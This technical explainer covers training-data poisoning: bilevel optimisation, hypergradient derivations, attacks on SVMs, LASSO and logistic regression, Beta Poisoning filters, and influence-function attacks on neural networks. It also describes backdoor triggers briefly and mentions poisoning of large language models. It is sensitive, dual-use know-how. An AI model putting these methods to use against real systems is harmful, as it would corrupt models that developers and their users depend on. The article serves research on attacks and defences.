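# Bilevel optimisation and GAN-based methods for generating poisoned training data

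## What training-time poisoning is and how it is measured

Training-time poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model fails in a way the attacker chose. Most papers call it data poisoning, and it belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning algorithms and defences against them. Some attackers just mislabel examples, while others compute harmful data using bilevel optimisation or generative adversarial networks (GANs). Bilevel optimisation methods calculate how each training point changes the trained model, and GANs learn to produce harmful points that resemble genuine ones.

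Attackers can poison training data because developers rarely produce all of it themselves. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes an active route, in which the attacker sends corrupted samples directly to a chatbot, a spam filter or a database of user profiles, and a passive one, in which the attacker puts them on the web and waits for someone to collect them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case of poisoning. Microsoft built Tay to learn language from its users, and they were able to teach it offensive statements without an optimiser.

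### Training, and where poisoning enters

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training set contains examples with their correct answers, such as images of handwritten digits labelled 0 to 9. The loss measures how wrong the classifier's outputs are. A common loss for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label, which is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. Training changes the parameters, usually in many small steps, until the loss on the training set is low.

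Developers hold some data back from training because a low training loss does not show that the model works on new examples. They use a validation set to check the model while they are still making choices about it, and a test set only for the final measurement. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For their attacks, Lu and colleagues used 42,000 of the training images for training and the other 18,000 for validation. In poisoning research, the attacker also uses the validation set to measure how much harm a candidate set of poisoned points does. The test set then shows whether the harm extends to data that played no part in the attack.

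*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poisoning from two kinds of attack that leave training alone. In evasion attacks, the attacker perturbs an input to a finished model. In model attacks, the attacker tampers directly with the model's parameters or structure. An evasion attacker has to disguise each input separately because the model is fixed. Poisoning changes the model itself, so ordinary users can encounter failures on inputs that nobody has altered. A poisoning attack is harder to calculate, however, because the attacker has to predict how training on the data will change the model.

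### What the attacker wants, changes and knows

Researchers classify poisoning attacks by their goal. Cinà and colleagues use the example of a road-sign classifier. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on test data in general, for instance by shifting the boundary between "stop" and "speed limit" so that the model misclassifies many ordinary stop signs. A targeted attack changes the prediction on chosen inputs, such as one specific stop sign, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged. In a backdoor attack, the model misclassifies any stop sign that carries a trigger, a pattern the attacker planted in the training data, but classifies other stop signs correctly. A trigger can be a small patch in a corner, a faint pattern blended over the whole image, or a real object such as a pair of sunglasses in a face-recognition system. Only the backdoor attack requires the attacker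 to alter inputs at test time as well.

How an attack's success is measured depends on its goal. For an indiscriminate attack, the usual measure is the fall in test accuracy, in percentage points, between a model trained on clean data and one trained on the poisoned set. Targeted and backdoor attacks need two measures: how often the model gives the chosen or triggered inputs the attacker's label, and how accurate it is on all other inputs. A high success rate means less if clean accuracy falls sharply, since the owner would notice. Similarly, Cinà and colleagues rule out accuracy-lowering attacks by a contractor who trains the model for a client, because the client would test the model and reject it.

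Attacks also differ in what they change. A label-flip attack leaves the inputs alone and gives some of them wrong labels. Clean-label poisoning alters the inputs while the labels still look correct to a person, which matters when human annotators check or assign the labels. Use of the term varies. Cinà and colleagues reserve "clean-label" for slight, imperceptible changes. Lu and colleagues apply it to their own attack because they keep the original labels, although they report that the poisoned digits they computed against logistic regression are visibly different from clean ones.

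Anyone who can contribute to a public data source can add points to it, but altering data the developer already holds normally requires a break-in. Lu and colleagues consider alteration the less realistic assumption, except when owners perturb their own images before release so that nobody can train a useful model on them. Researchers call such images unlearnable examples. These owners control every image, whereas an outsider who poisons a scraped collection controls a small part of it. Cinà and colleagues call control over a large fraction of the training set "a very demanding setting".

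Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the type of model, the training procedure and the parameters. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, assumed that the attacker knew the training data. They conceded that this is generally unrealistic but defended it as a worst-case analysis. An attacker who knows less can collect similar data, train a surrogate for the victim's model, and compute the poisoned points against the surrogate. The attack succeeds only if the points transfer, meaning that they also harm the victim's model. Papers often call this a black-box attack, although the attacker still needs some idea of the data or the model. Zhao and colleagues use a separate "grey-box" class for partial knowledge. Lu and colleagues define a "training-only" attacker, who knows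 the training data, the model and the training procedure, and lacks only the test data. Comparing results therefore requires checking what each paper's label assumes the attacker knows.

### The bilevel problem

An attacker who wants the most harmful points has to solve one optimisation problem that contains another. For an indiscriminate attack it reads:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

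Here $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean training set, $D_p$ the set of poisoned points, $D_{\text{val}}$ the clean validation set, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. The attacker chooses the poisoned points that make the loss on validation data as large as possible, given that the model will minimise its loss on the clean and poisoned training data together. The attacker's choice is the outer problem, and the model's minimisation, which is ordinary training, is the inner problem. There is usually a limit on the number of poisoned points and another on what they may look like, such as a maximum change to any pixel.

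The poisoned data $D_p$ affects the validation loss, which the attacker maximises, only through the parameters that training produces. Changing a pixel in a poisoned image shifts those parameters, which changes the loss. To improve a poisoned point step by step, the attacker therefore needs the hypergradient, the derivative of the validation loss with respect to the poisoned data, taken through the training of the model. Researchers can compute it exactly for some simple models but approximate it for neural networks.

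The attacker maximises loss on a clean validation set because training loss, though far easier to maximise, can be high even when the model predicts well on genuine data. A few absurd points that no model could fit would raise the training loss without making those predictions worse. Lu and colleagues make this objection to the simplified version of the problem, in which attacker and model share one loss. The validation set ties the attacker's objective to clean data, but it is only a sample. In the experiments of Biggio and colleagues, with 500 validation images, validation error generally overstated error on the much larger test set.

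For the other two goals, only the outer problem changes. In Cinà and colleagues' formulation, the attacker minimises the sum of two losses, one on ordinary validation data to keep the model accurate and one on target inputs with the labels the attacker wants. For a backdoor attack, the target inputs are validation examples with the trigger added. Some targeted attacks optimise against the exact test image the attacker wants misclassified instead of using validation examples in its place. This is easier, and success on that image does not imply success on another photograph of the same object.

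The bilevel problem is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as possible. The attacker is the leader, and the developer follows by training the model. This formulation assumes that the developer trains as the attacker expects and does not screen the data first.

### Generators and filters

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$ and turns it into an artificial example $G(z)$, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ receives genuine examples mixed with generated ones and outputs, for each, a probability that it is genuine. Training alternates. One step adjusts the discriminator to raise its scores on genuine examples and lower them on generated ones; the next adjusts the generator so that its output scores higher. In symbols the two networks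 pull one quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $x$ is a genuine example and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. If training goes well, the generated examples come to resemble the genuine ones so closely that the discriminator can do no better than answer one half every time. Nothing in this objective is harmful. An ordinary GAN produces plausible data, and to turn it into an attack researchers add a term that rewards damage to a classifier, as in pGAN, a design from 2019. A generator can also work without a discriminator, trained only for damage, so a generator-based attack is not always a GAN-based one.

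An outlier filter is the simplest form of data sanitisation, the removal of suspicious points from the training data. The developer scores and ranks every training point by how unusual it is, discards those above some threshold, and trains on the rest. The score might be the point's distance from the average of its class, or its loss under a preliminary model, because a mislabelled example should fit badly. Lu and colleagues tested a loss-based filter that removes the 3% of points with the largest loss. Such a filter discards 3% of the data even when none of it is poisoned, and the genuine examples it is most likely to discard are the unusual ones. The developer also computes the averages, or trains the preliminary model, on data that already contain the poisoned points, so a group of poisoned points close together can make one another look normal. Cinà and colleagues cite an attack by Pang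 Wei Koh and colleagues that places points in this way to get past outlier detection. GANs appeal to attackers who expect a filter largely because a GAN's discriminator is itself a kind of learned filter.

### Counting the poisoning budget

The poisoning budget is the number of poisoned points as a share of the training data, but studies differ on which training data they count. Lu and colleagues divide by the size of the clean set, so with a budget of $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the final set is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. A budget of 3% is therefore 2.9% of the final set, while a budget of 100%, which adds one poisoned point for every clean one, is only half of it. Other studies divide by the total, and studies that alter points in place lose a clean example for each poisoned one. For a clean set of 1,000 examples, the conventions compare as follows.

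| Reported budget | Poisoned points | Clean points left | Poisoned share of final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the clean set, added | 200 | 1,000 | 16.7% |
| 20% of the total, added | 250 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 20% altered in place | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 100% of the clean set, added | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 100% altered in place | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

The last two rows give the same percentage for very different attacks. An experiment with unlearnable examples, for which Lu and colleagues switch to counting poison as a share of the total, illustrates the difference. They trained ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 94.95% after training on clean data, 85.77% when their method had poisoned 80% of the final training set, and 16.65% at 100%. Most of the drop came with the loss of the last clean fifth. An attacker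 who can only add points cannot cause that loss, however many they add, because the original clean data stays in the training set.

A poisoning budget given as a percentage also doesn't show how large the training set was. Biggio and colleagues trained on 100 images, so a single poisoned point was a budget of 1% of the clean set. A neural-network attack from 2017 used 1,000 images, and some later work used all 60,000 MNIST training images. Lu and colleagues found that, at a fixed budget of 3% of the clean set, two of the earlier attacks became less effective as the training set grew. A large effect at 3% of 100 points is therefore weak evidence about the effect at 3% of 60,000. Using a small subset also makes running times look better, because many older methods compute poisoned points one by one and a smaller set requires fewer of them. To compare attacks, readers need to know the number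 of clean points, the number of poisoned points, and whether the attacker added the poisoned points or replaced clean points with them. Papers do not always report all of this next to the headline figure.

### From spam filters to the present

Marco Barreno and colleagues set out the general idea of poisoning in 2006, and Blaine Nelson and colleagues published an attack on a learning spam filter in 2008. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues, including Nelson, followed the gradient of the validation loss to compute poisoned points for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Luis Muñoz-González and colleagues applied the bilevel approach to neural networks in 2017. Other researchers first trained a generator to produce poisoned points that year, and pGAN followed in 2019. Two attacks from 2020, MetaPoison and Witches' Brew, extended targeted clean-label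 poisoning to larger image classifiers. Lu and colleagues tested bilevel and generator-based attacks on a common benchmark in 2022, and since 2024 researchers have calculated gradients through whole training runs. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues listed poisoning studies for large language models at several stages of training, from pre-training on web text to the later adjustment to human preferences.

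## Convex models: the attack gradient computed exactly, 2012–2015

Researchers first applied gradient methods to the bilevel problem in attacks on support vector machines, linear regression and logistic regression. Training these models means minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, so any point where the loss stops falling is a global minimum. An attacker can therefore work out from the trained model alone how it will change when a poisoned point moves, and the hypergradient has an exact formula.

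### The derivation

Suppose the attacker adds one poisoned point with a fixed label and can move its features $x_c$. The developer trains on the clean points and the poisoned one together and arrives at parameters $\theta^*$, which minimise the training loss $L_{\text{tr}}(\theta, x_c)$. At the minimum of a smooth function the slope is zero in every direction, so

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{tr}}(\theta^*, x_c) = 0.$$

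This is the stationarity condition. It holds wherever the attacker puts the point, because the developer trains afresh each time and $\theta^*$ shifts to keep the left-hand side at zero. The derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $x_c$ must therefore be zero too. But $x_c$ affects that expression in two ways, directly and through $\theta^*$, which gives two terms:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx_c} + M = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2_{\theta\theta} L_{\text{tr}}, \quad M = \nabla^2_{\theta x_c} L_{\text{tr}}.$$

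$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters, and it measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained model. $M$ is the mixed derivative: how much the slope at the current parameters changes when the poisoned point moves and the parameters stay put. Rearranging gives the change in the trained model,

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx_c} = -H^{-1} M.$$

Moving the point pushes on the parameters with force $M$, and the curvature $H$ resists. Where the loss curves steeply the parameters hardly move, and where it is shallow they slide a long way. The chain rule then supplies the effect on the validation loss:

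$$\frac{dL_{\text{val}}}{dx_c} = -\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1} M.$$

The gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poisoned point has no direct term, because the point affects the loss only through the model. This gradient is computed by implicit differentiation and is called the implicit hypergradient. The attacker moves the point a small step along it, retrains the model and computes the gradient again.

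### A worked example

Fitting the line $y = wx$ to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) by least squares gives a slope of $w = \sum xy / \sum x^2 = 5/5 = 1$. If an attacker adds the poisoned point (1, −2), the sums become 3 and 6, and the slope falls to 0.5.

With half the squared error as the training loss, the Hessian is the sum of the squared x-values, 6. The mixed derivative is $2wx_c - y_c$, which is 1 + 2 = 3. The slope's derivative with respect to the poisoned point's x-value is therefore −3/6 = −0.5, so moving the point to the right lowers the slope further.

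Let the validation set be the single point (1, 1). The validation loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, or 0.125 at the current slope, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is −0.5. Multiplying the two derivatives gives a hypergradient of +0.25. If that rate held for a whole unit, moving the point to (2, −2) would raise the loss to 0.375. Refitting the line gives a slope of 1/9 and a loss of about 0.395. The prediction is slightly low because the hypergradient changes as the point moves, so attackers take small steps and recompute it.

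### What the formula needs, and what it costs

Without convexity, the stationarity condition does not identify the trained model. A neural network's loss has many stationary points, and training may end near any of them or stop before reaching one. Convexity alone is also insufficient, because a convex loss can be flat at its minimum, in which case many models fit equally well and the Hessian has no inverse.

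Developers often add a penalty on large parameters for their own reasons, and this removes the flat directions. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) proves this for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. A penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared length of the parameter vector adds $2\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so there is exactly one minimum and the Hessian always has an inverse. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) explains that when the inner problem is convex but lacks this extra curvature, the outer objective may have several values at the same point or jump between them. Their method regularises the inner problem in two ways and then shrinks the regularisation. They prove that it converges to stationary points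 of the outer problem, which need not be its best solutions.

The formula also requires second derivatives, so the training loss has to be smooth. Two popular convex models have losses with kinks. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which is zero for points classified correctly by a large enough margin and rises linearly for the rest. The LASSO, a form of linear regression, uses an absolute-value penalty. Both early attacks described below had to work around these kinks.

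The inverse Hessian is the hardest part of the formula to compute. A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and solving a general linear system of that size directly takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. A linear classifier for MNIST images has 785 parameters (one per pixel and an offset), so its Hessian has about 616,000 entries, which a laptop can easily invert. For a network with a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries and takes up about four terabytes in single precision. The attacker can avoid computing the full inverse by solving one linear system, $Hv = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$, and using the vector $v$ for all the poisoned points, but has to solve it again each time the model changes. Attackers of neural networks later turned to unrolling, which differentiates through the training steps and needs no inverse.

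### Support vector machines

Biggio and colleagues derived the gradient for the support vector machine (SVM) in 2012. A trained SVM gives each training point $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ between zero and a fixed ceiling, and the weights fall into three groups. Points exactly on the margin have intermediate weights. Points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary have the maximum weight, and points safely beyond the margin have weight zero and no influence on the model. For one coordinate $u$ of the poisoned point, differentiating the SVM's optimality conditions gives two equations:

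$$y_s\,b' + Q_{ss}\,\alpha_s' = -\alpha_c\,Q_{sc}', \qquad y_s^{\top}\alpha_s' = 0.$$

A prime marks the derivative with respect to $u$, $b$ is the offset of the boundary, and $y_s$ and $\alpha_s$ are the labels and weights of the points on the margin. $Q_{ss}$ contains the similarities between those points, signed by their labels, and $Q_{sc}$ contains their similarities to the poisoned point. Solving the two equations together again gives minus an inverse matrix times the disturbance that the poisoned point causes. But this matrix has just one more row than there are points on the margin, so its size does not depend on the number of pixels.

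The factor $\alpha_c$ is the weight that the SVM gives to the poisoned point. If the point moves beyond the margin on the side that matches its label, $\alpha_c$ becomes zero, the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls. The formula also holds only while every training point stays in its group. Biggio and colleagues therefore moved the poisoned point in many tiny steps of fixed length and updated the SVM after each one, a procedure they called crude.

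The formula depends on the poisoned point only through its similarities to other points. SVMs draw curved boundaries by using a different similarity function, called a kernel, so the same attack works on nonlinear SVMs. The attack also produces an actual input, such as an image. Earlier attacks on nonlinear models produced points in the model's internal feature space, which an attacker has no practical way to submit.

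Biggio and colleagues first tested the method on artificial two-dimensional data. To check it by brute force, they placed the poisoned point at positions across a square, trained an SVM for each, and mapped the validation loss. Gradient ascent reached a good local maximum when the SVM's boundary was curved. With a straight boundary, the loss can grow without limit because a point has more influence the further away it is, so they confined the point to a box, and gradient ascent moved it to a corner.

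The test on real data used a linear SVM trained on pairs of MNIST digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0). Each attack began with a copy of an image from one class, given the label of the other. In the runs shown, adding a single poisoned image to 100 clean ones raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting image was already mislabelled, so the first point on each error curve gives the effect of a plain label flip. The optimised image raised the error far more. Optimisation also straightened the bottom of a 7 labelled as 1, making it look more like a 1, and rounded the lower part of a 9 labelled as 8.

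Those figures come from individual examples. When Biggio and colleagues averaged over repeated random samples, the error rose steadily as they added points but varied a great deal from run to run, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. They optimised the points one at a time and expected that optimising them together would do more harm. They also named two obstacles to real attacks. The attacker has to control the labels, which a spammer cannot do when recipients label the messages. For data such as email, the attacker also has to write a real message whose features match the computed point.

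### Attacks with a chosen model as the goal

In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) showed that implicit differentiation works for any learner whose solution satisfies suitable Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the kind of optimality conditions Biggio and colleagues had used for a single model. They demonstrated attacks on SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression.

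They also changed the attacker's objective. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows a student's learning algorithm should choose examples so that the student arrives at a particular model, and a poisoning attacker is a teacher with bad intentions. Slides that accompanied the work, Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, give the general problem as

$$\min_{D}\; R(\hat\theta) + c\,E(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = A(D),$$

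where $A$ is the learning algorithm, $R$ measures how far the resulting model is from the one the teacher wants, $E$ is the effort of supplying the dataset $D$, and $c$ sets the price of effort. Biggio and colleagues had maximised error with a fixed number of points. An attacker in this framework can instead name a set of parameters, for example a spam filter that ignores certain words, and look for the smallest change to the data that produces it.

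The evidence for logistic regression was thin. According to Costa and colleagues, Mei and Zhu tested logistic regression on one dataset, Spambase, a collection of emails described by word and character frequencies. They made up target parameters and found poisoned data from which the model learned something close to them. This shows that the optimiser can steer the model to a chosen target, but it does not show how much a real spammer would gain.

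Zhu also noted that the bilevel problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In another paper from 2015, *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu avoided this difficulty for one family of attacks by recasting them as submodular maximisation. A function of a set is submodular if each new element adds less the larger the set already is. If the function also never decreases as the set grows, adding the best element at each step under a fixed budget reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. Gradient ascent on the general problem has no comparable guarantee.

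### Feature selection

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) next attacked feature selection, the choice of which inputs a model uses, as it happens during the training of three kinds of linear model. The LASSO penalises the absolute size of the weights, which drives many to exactly zero and so discards those features. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without removing them, and the elastic net mixes the two penalties.

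The absolute value has a kink at zero, where any slope between −1 and +1 is admissible, so an attacker who had to try them all would face an enormous search. Xiao and colleagues avoided this search by calculating the slope from the trained model's optimality condition, which leaves only one candidate. They then had to solve a linear system with one equation per feature and one for the offset. They adjusted all the poisoning points in turn, repeatedly, until the attacker's objective stopped improving, whereas Biggio and colleagues had fixed each point before adding the next.

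Their test case was a malicious-PDF detector that counts how often each of 114 keywords occurs. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and averaged the results over five random draws. Adding 75 poisoned points, 20% of the resulting training set, raised the LASSO's error from about 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random training points and flipping their labels did much less harm.

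Poisoning changed the selected features sooner than the error rate. Xiao and colleagues compared the top features before and after poisoning with an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. For sets of 30 out of 114 keywords, a score of 0 means that the poisoned model kept about eight of its original features. The LASSO's score fell nearly to 0 when poisoned points were less than 5% of the total, at most 15 points added to 300 clean ones. A developer who uses the selected features to understand what marks a file as malicious would be misled well before accuracy collapsed.

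Ridge regression held up best, probably because it spreads its weight over many features and each training point matters less. The LASSO was vulnerable even though statisticians value its penalty for robustness. Xiao and colleagues argue that the penalty protects against random noise, while poisoned points all push in the same direction.

They also repeated the attack with a surrogate training set of 300 other files and saw no substantial difference. This only partly weakens the objection that an attacker needs the victim's actual data, because the surrogate files came from the same collection and the attacker still knew the features and the learning algorithm.

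### Why the gradient finds only a local optimum

A convex training problem does not make the attacker's problem convex. The line from the worked example is enough to show it. Keep the poisoned point's y-value at −2, slide it along the x-axis, and refit the line each time:

| x-value of the poisoned point | Fitted slope | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.238 | 0.290 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.85 | 1.171 | 0.015 |
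| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.395 |
| 5.85 | −0.171 | 0.685 |
| 20 | −0.086 | 0.590 |

The loss has two peaks, at −0.85 and 5.85. An attacker who starts at 1 and follows the hypergradient in small steps reaches the higher peak, at 5.85. Starting anywhere between −2 and 0 leads to the lower peak, where the hypergradient is zero and the loss is 0.015, about a forty-seventh of the loss at the higher peak. From a start to the left of −2, the point keeps moving outwards indefinitely and the loss rises slowly towards 0.5. The hypergradient is exact in all three cases, but it only describes how the loss changes near the current point.

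Trying several starting positions helps, and with one coordinate an attacker can scan the whole axis. A hundred poisoned images of 784 pixels have 78,400 coordinates, which is too many to scan. The damage that a gradient attack achieves is therefore a lower bound on what is possible, so a defender cannot conclude from the failure of one such attack that a model is safe.

### The search for certified solutions

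Costa and colleagues tried to close this gap for logistic regression. Their attacker adds a fixed number of points and chooses their features, within the range of the clean data, to maximise the loss on the clean training set. The labels are set in advance and alternate between the two classes. Because the penalty guarantees a single trained model, they could replace the inner problem with its stationarity condition without changing the solutions. The resulting single-level problem still contains the S-shaped logistic function, which is not convex.

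They removed that function with an inequality from convex analysis. Write $\phi(t) = \log(1+e^t)$ for the loss on one example and $\phi^*$ for its convex conjugate, a companion function defined from it. For any $t$ and any $a$ between 0 and 1,

$$\phi(t) + \phi^*(a) - a\,t \;\ge\; 0,$$

and the left-hand side is zero only when $a$ equals the logistic function of $t$. No term of this kind can be negative, so if the sum over all training examples is at most zero, each one must be exactly zero. A single convex constraint on the sum thus does the work of the logistic function for every example. After a change of variables, the only non-convex parts left are products of two bounded quantities.

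A global solver can handle such products by branch and bound. It divides the range of the variables into boxes and computes an upper bound on the loss that any attack inside each box could cause. It then discards boxes whose bound is lower than the loss from the best attack found so far. When that loss equals the highest remaining bound, the solver has proved the attack optimal.

This never happened in the experiments, where all 128 runs hit the one-hour time limit. Costa and colleagues tested four variants of the method on eight datasets, with roughly 64 to 1,380 clean training points, at most 58 features, and budgets of 5% to 20% of the clean set. They obtained a gap, the percentage by which the best possible attack could still exceed the best one found. Four of the datasets show the range. The falls in accuracy come from a separate experiment with a fast local solver, averaged over five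 splits of the data.

| Dataset | Clean training points | Fall in accuracy at 5% / 20% budget (points) | Smallest gap at 5% / 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | about 205 | 1.4 / 9.9 | 62% / 70% |
| Banknote (forgeries) | about 412 | 13.2 / 28.7 | 18% / 26% |
| Spambase (spam) | about 1,380 | 26.0 / 26.7 | 6% / 12% |
| Smarket (share prices) | about 375 | 1.2 / 0.3 | 4% / 16% |

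On Spambase at the 5% budget, no attack could raise the loss by more than about 6% beyond the best one found, so local methods are already close to the limit. On Biopsy, much stronger attacks may exist, or the upper bound may just be loose. The Smarket figures mean little, because the clean model was right only 51% of the time, which left little accuracy for an attack to remove. All the upper bounds strictly apply to a very slightly restricted version of the problem, because the solver could not evaluate logarithms of numbers too close to zero.

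The new formulation cut the gap by a median factor of 1.6 compared with the direct one, and by 4.35 at best, although the advantage shrank as the budget grew. Costa and colleagues see the proven upper bounds on the damage as a starting point for defences, since gradient attacks cannot provide them.

Results for regression are no larger in scale. According to Costa and colleagues, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues (2025) attacked ridge regression on data with both numerical and categorical features, but could solve only toy examples to global optimality and used a heuristic for the rest. Şuvak and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on linear regression that beat an earlier algorithm.

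The local attacks, by contrast, are fast. Costa and colleagues' local solver, run from five random starting points, took less than a second on average for seven of the eight datasets and between 8 and 68 seconds on Spambase. But it kept the strength of the penalty fixed, whereas a developer may well choose it by validation. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2021) modelled this choice for logistic regression, the chosen penalty grew with the number of poisoned points. The larger penalty partly offset the attack but also shrank the model's weights towards zero.

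### Poisoning linear classifiers without the bilevel problem

In 2021 a group led by Antonio Cinà asked whether any of this machinery was necessary. The title of their paper, *The Hammer and the Nut*, casts bilevel optimisation as the hammer and the linear classifier as the nut. Their attack, Beta Poisoning, never trains the victim's model at all. It places points where the target class is densest and gives them the other class's label:

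$$\max_{\beta}\; P(x_p \mid y_t), \qquad x_p = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i x_i .$$

The $x_i$ are $k$ genuine examples of the target class $y_t$, and the poisoned point $x_p$ is a weighted mixture of them. $P$ is an estimate of how common such a point is in that class, computed by placing a small bell curve on each known example and adding the curves. Gradient ascent adjusts only the $k$ weights instead of every pixel, and it needs neither a Hessian nor retraining.

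A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so it cannot put a cluster in the middle of one class on the other side without misclassifying many genuine points around it. A nonlinear model can draw a small boundary around just the cluster, which is why the Beta Poisoning shortcut is better suited to attacking linear models. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, describe the attack as needing far less computation than bilevel methods while remaining highly effective, especially on linear models. An attacker who only wants to damage a linear model therefore does not need the exact hypergradient.

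The shortcut leaves a conspicuous pattern, however. The densest part of a class is near its mean, so the poisoned points crowd together there, far from the class whose label they carry. Gulciftci and Gursoy built four filters on this observation:

- One flags points whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is unusually small.
- Another measures how far each point labelled as the other class lies from the target class's mean, and flags those below a threshold.
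- A clustering filter uses the same distances but groups them automatically and flags the nearest group.
- The last compares the majority label among a point's closest neighbours with the majority in a neighbourhood twice as large, and flags the point if they differ.

They tested the filters on MNIST (4 against 6) and CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes against ships) with a poisoning budget of 20%. The CIFAR-10 scores are consistent with using only part of the clean set. Both filters with a distance threshold found every poisoned point and flagged no genuine ones. The clustering filter made no errors on MNIST and few on CIFAR-10, where about 5% of the points it flagged were genuine. The neighbourhood comparison caught at least 98% of the poisoned points, but 38–45% of the points it flagged were genuine. On the harder CIFAR-100 images, it classified only 75% of points correctly, fewer than if it had flagged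 nothing. The other three filters each classified more than 99% correctly.

The perfect scores are a best case, because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which points are poisoned. Outside a fairly narrow range of thresholds, the filters either missed poisoned points or discarded genuine ones. Two of the filters also need to know which class is under attack. The experiments measured detection, not the accuracy of a model trained on the filtered data, and the attacker did not try to evade the filters. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave such an attack to future work. One obvious candidate would spread the poisoned points out, making their cluster less dense but harder to recognise.

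## Neural networks: approximating the training run, 2017–2021

The exact hypergradient does not carry over to deep networks, because training usually stops short of a minimum, which violates the stationarity condition, and because the Hessian is too large to invert. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that the attacker would also have to retrain the network to high precision after every small change to a poisoned point, which takes too much computation.

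Networks start training from random parameters, so two runs on the same data can end near different minima. Implicit differentiation can still work. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) calls it a misconception that the method requires a convex loss, because a strict local minimum, where the loss rises in every direction, is enough. But the formula predicts only how that one minimum moves when the data changes, and the victim will train from a different random start. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) adds that even a small change in the data can send training to a different minimum, which no local derivative can predict.

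Between 2017 and 2020 researchers published four ways around these obstacles. Influence functions keep the exact formula but approximate the inverse Hessian. Back-gradient optimisation differentiates through a shortened training run, which need not reach a minimum. MetaPoison cuts the run to two steps and averages over many networks. Gradient matching uses one fixed network and requires no unrolling.

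### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea for small linear models, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to neural networks, mainly to find out which training examples lay behind a given prediction. If the weight of an example $z$ rises by a small amount $\epsilon$, the parameters move by

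$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*).$$

This is the same as the exact formula for a moving poisoned point, except that the slope of the example's loss replaces the mixed derivative $M$. Koh and Liang also derived the version with $M$ and describe the resulting attack as mathematically equivalent to the one Biggio and colleagues used on support vector machines.

Koh and Liang's advance was to approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the test-loss gradient without forming the Hessian. They did this by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, which takes about as long each time as computing an ordinary gradient. One variant used a single randomly chosen training example for each product. Where the loss curved downwards in some direction because training had not reached a minimum, they added a constant to the curvature in every direction. This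 damping makes the matrix invertible, but it also changes the problem. It has the same effect as penalising movement away from the current parameters.

For the attack, Koh and Liang trained Inception v3, a large image-recognition network, on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they altered training images, but not their labels, to try to make the network misclassify that test image. Altering one training image, 0.06% of the total, worked for 57% of the test images. Altering two worked for 77%, and altering ten worked for all but one. They also attacked 30 photographs of a single dog together, and altering one training image flipped the predictions on 16 of them. That training image showed both a dog and a fish, and the network had been less confident about it than about any other training image.

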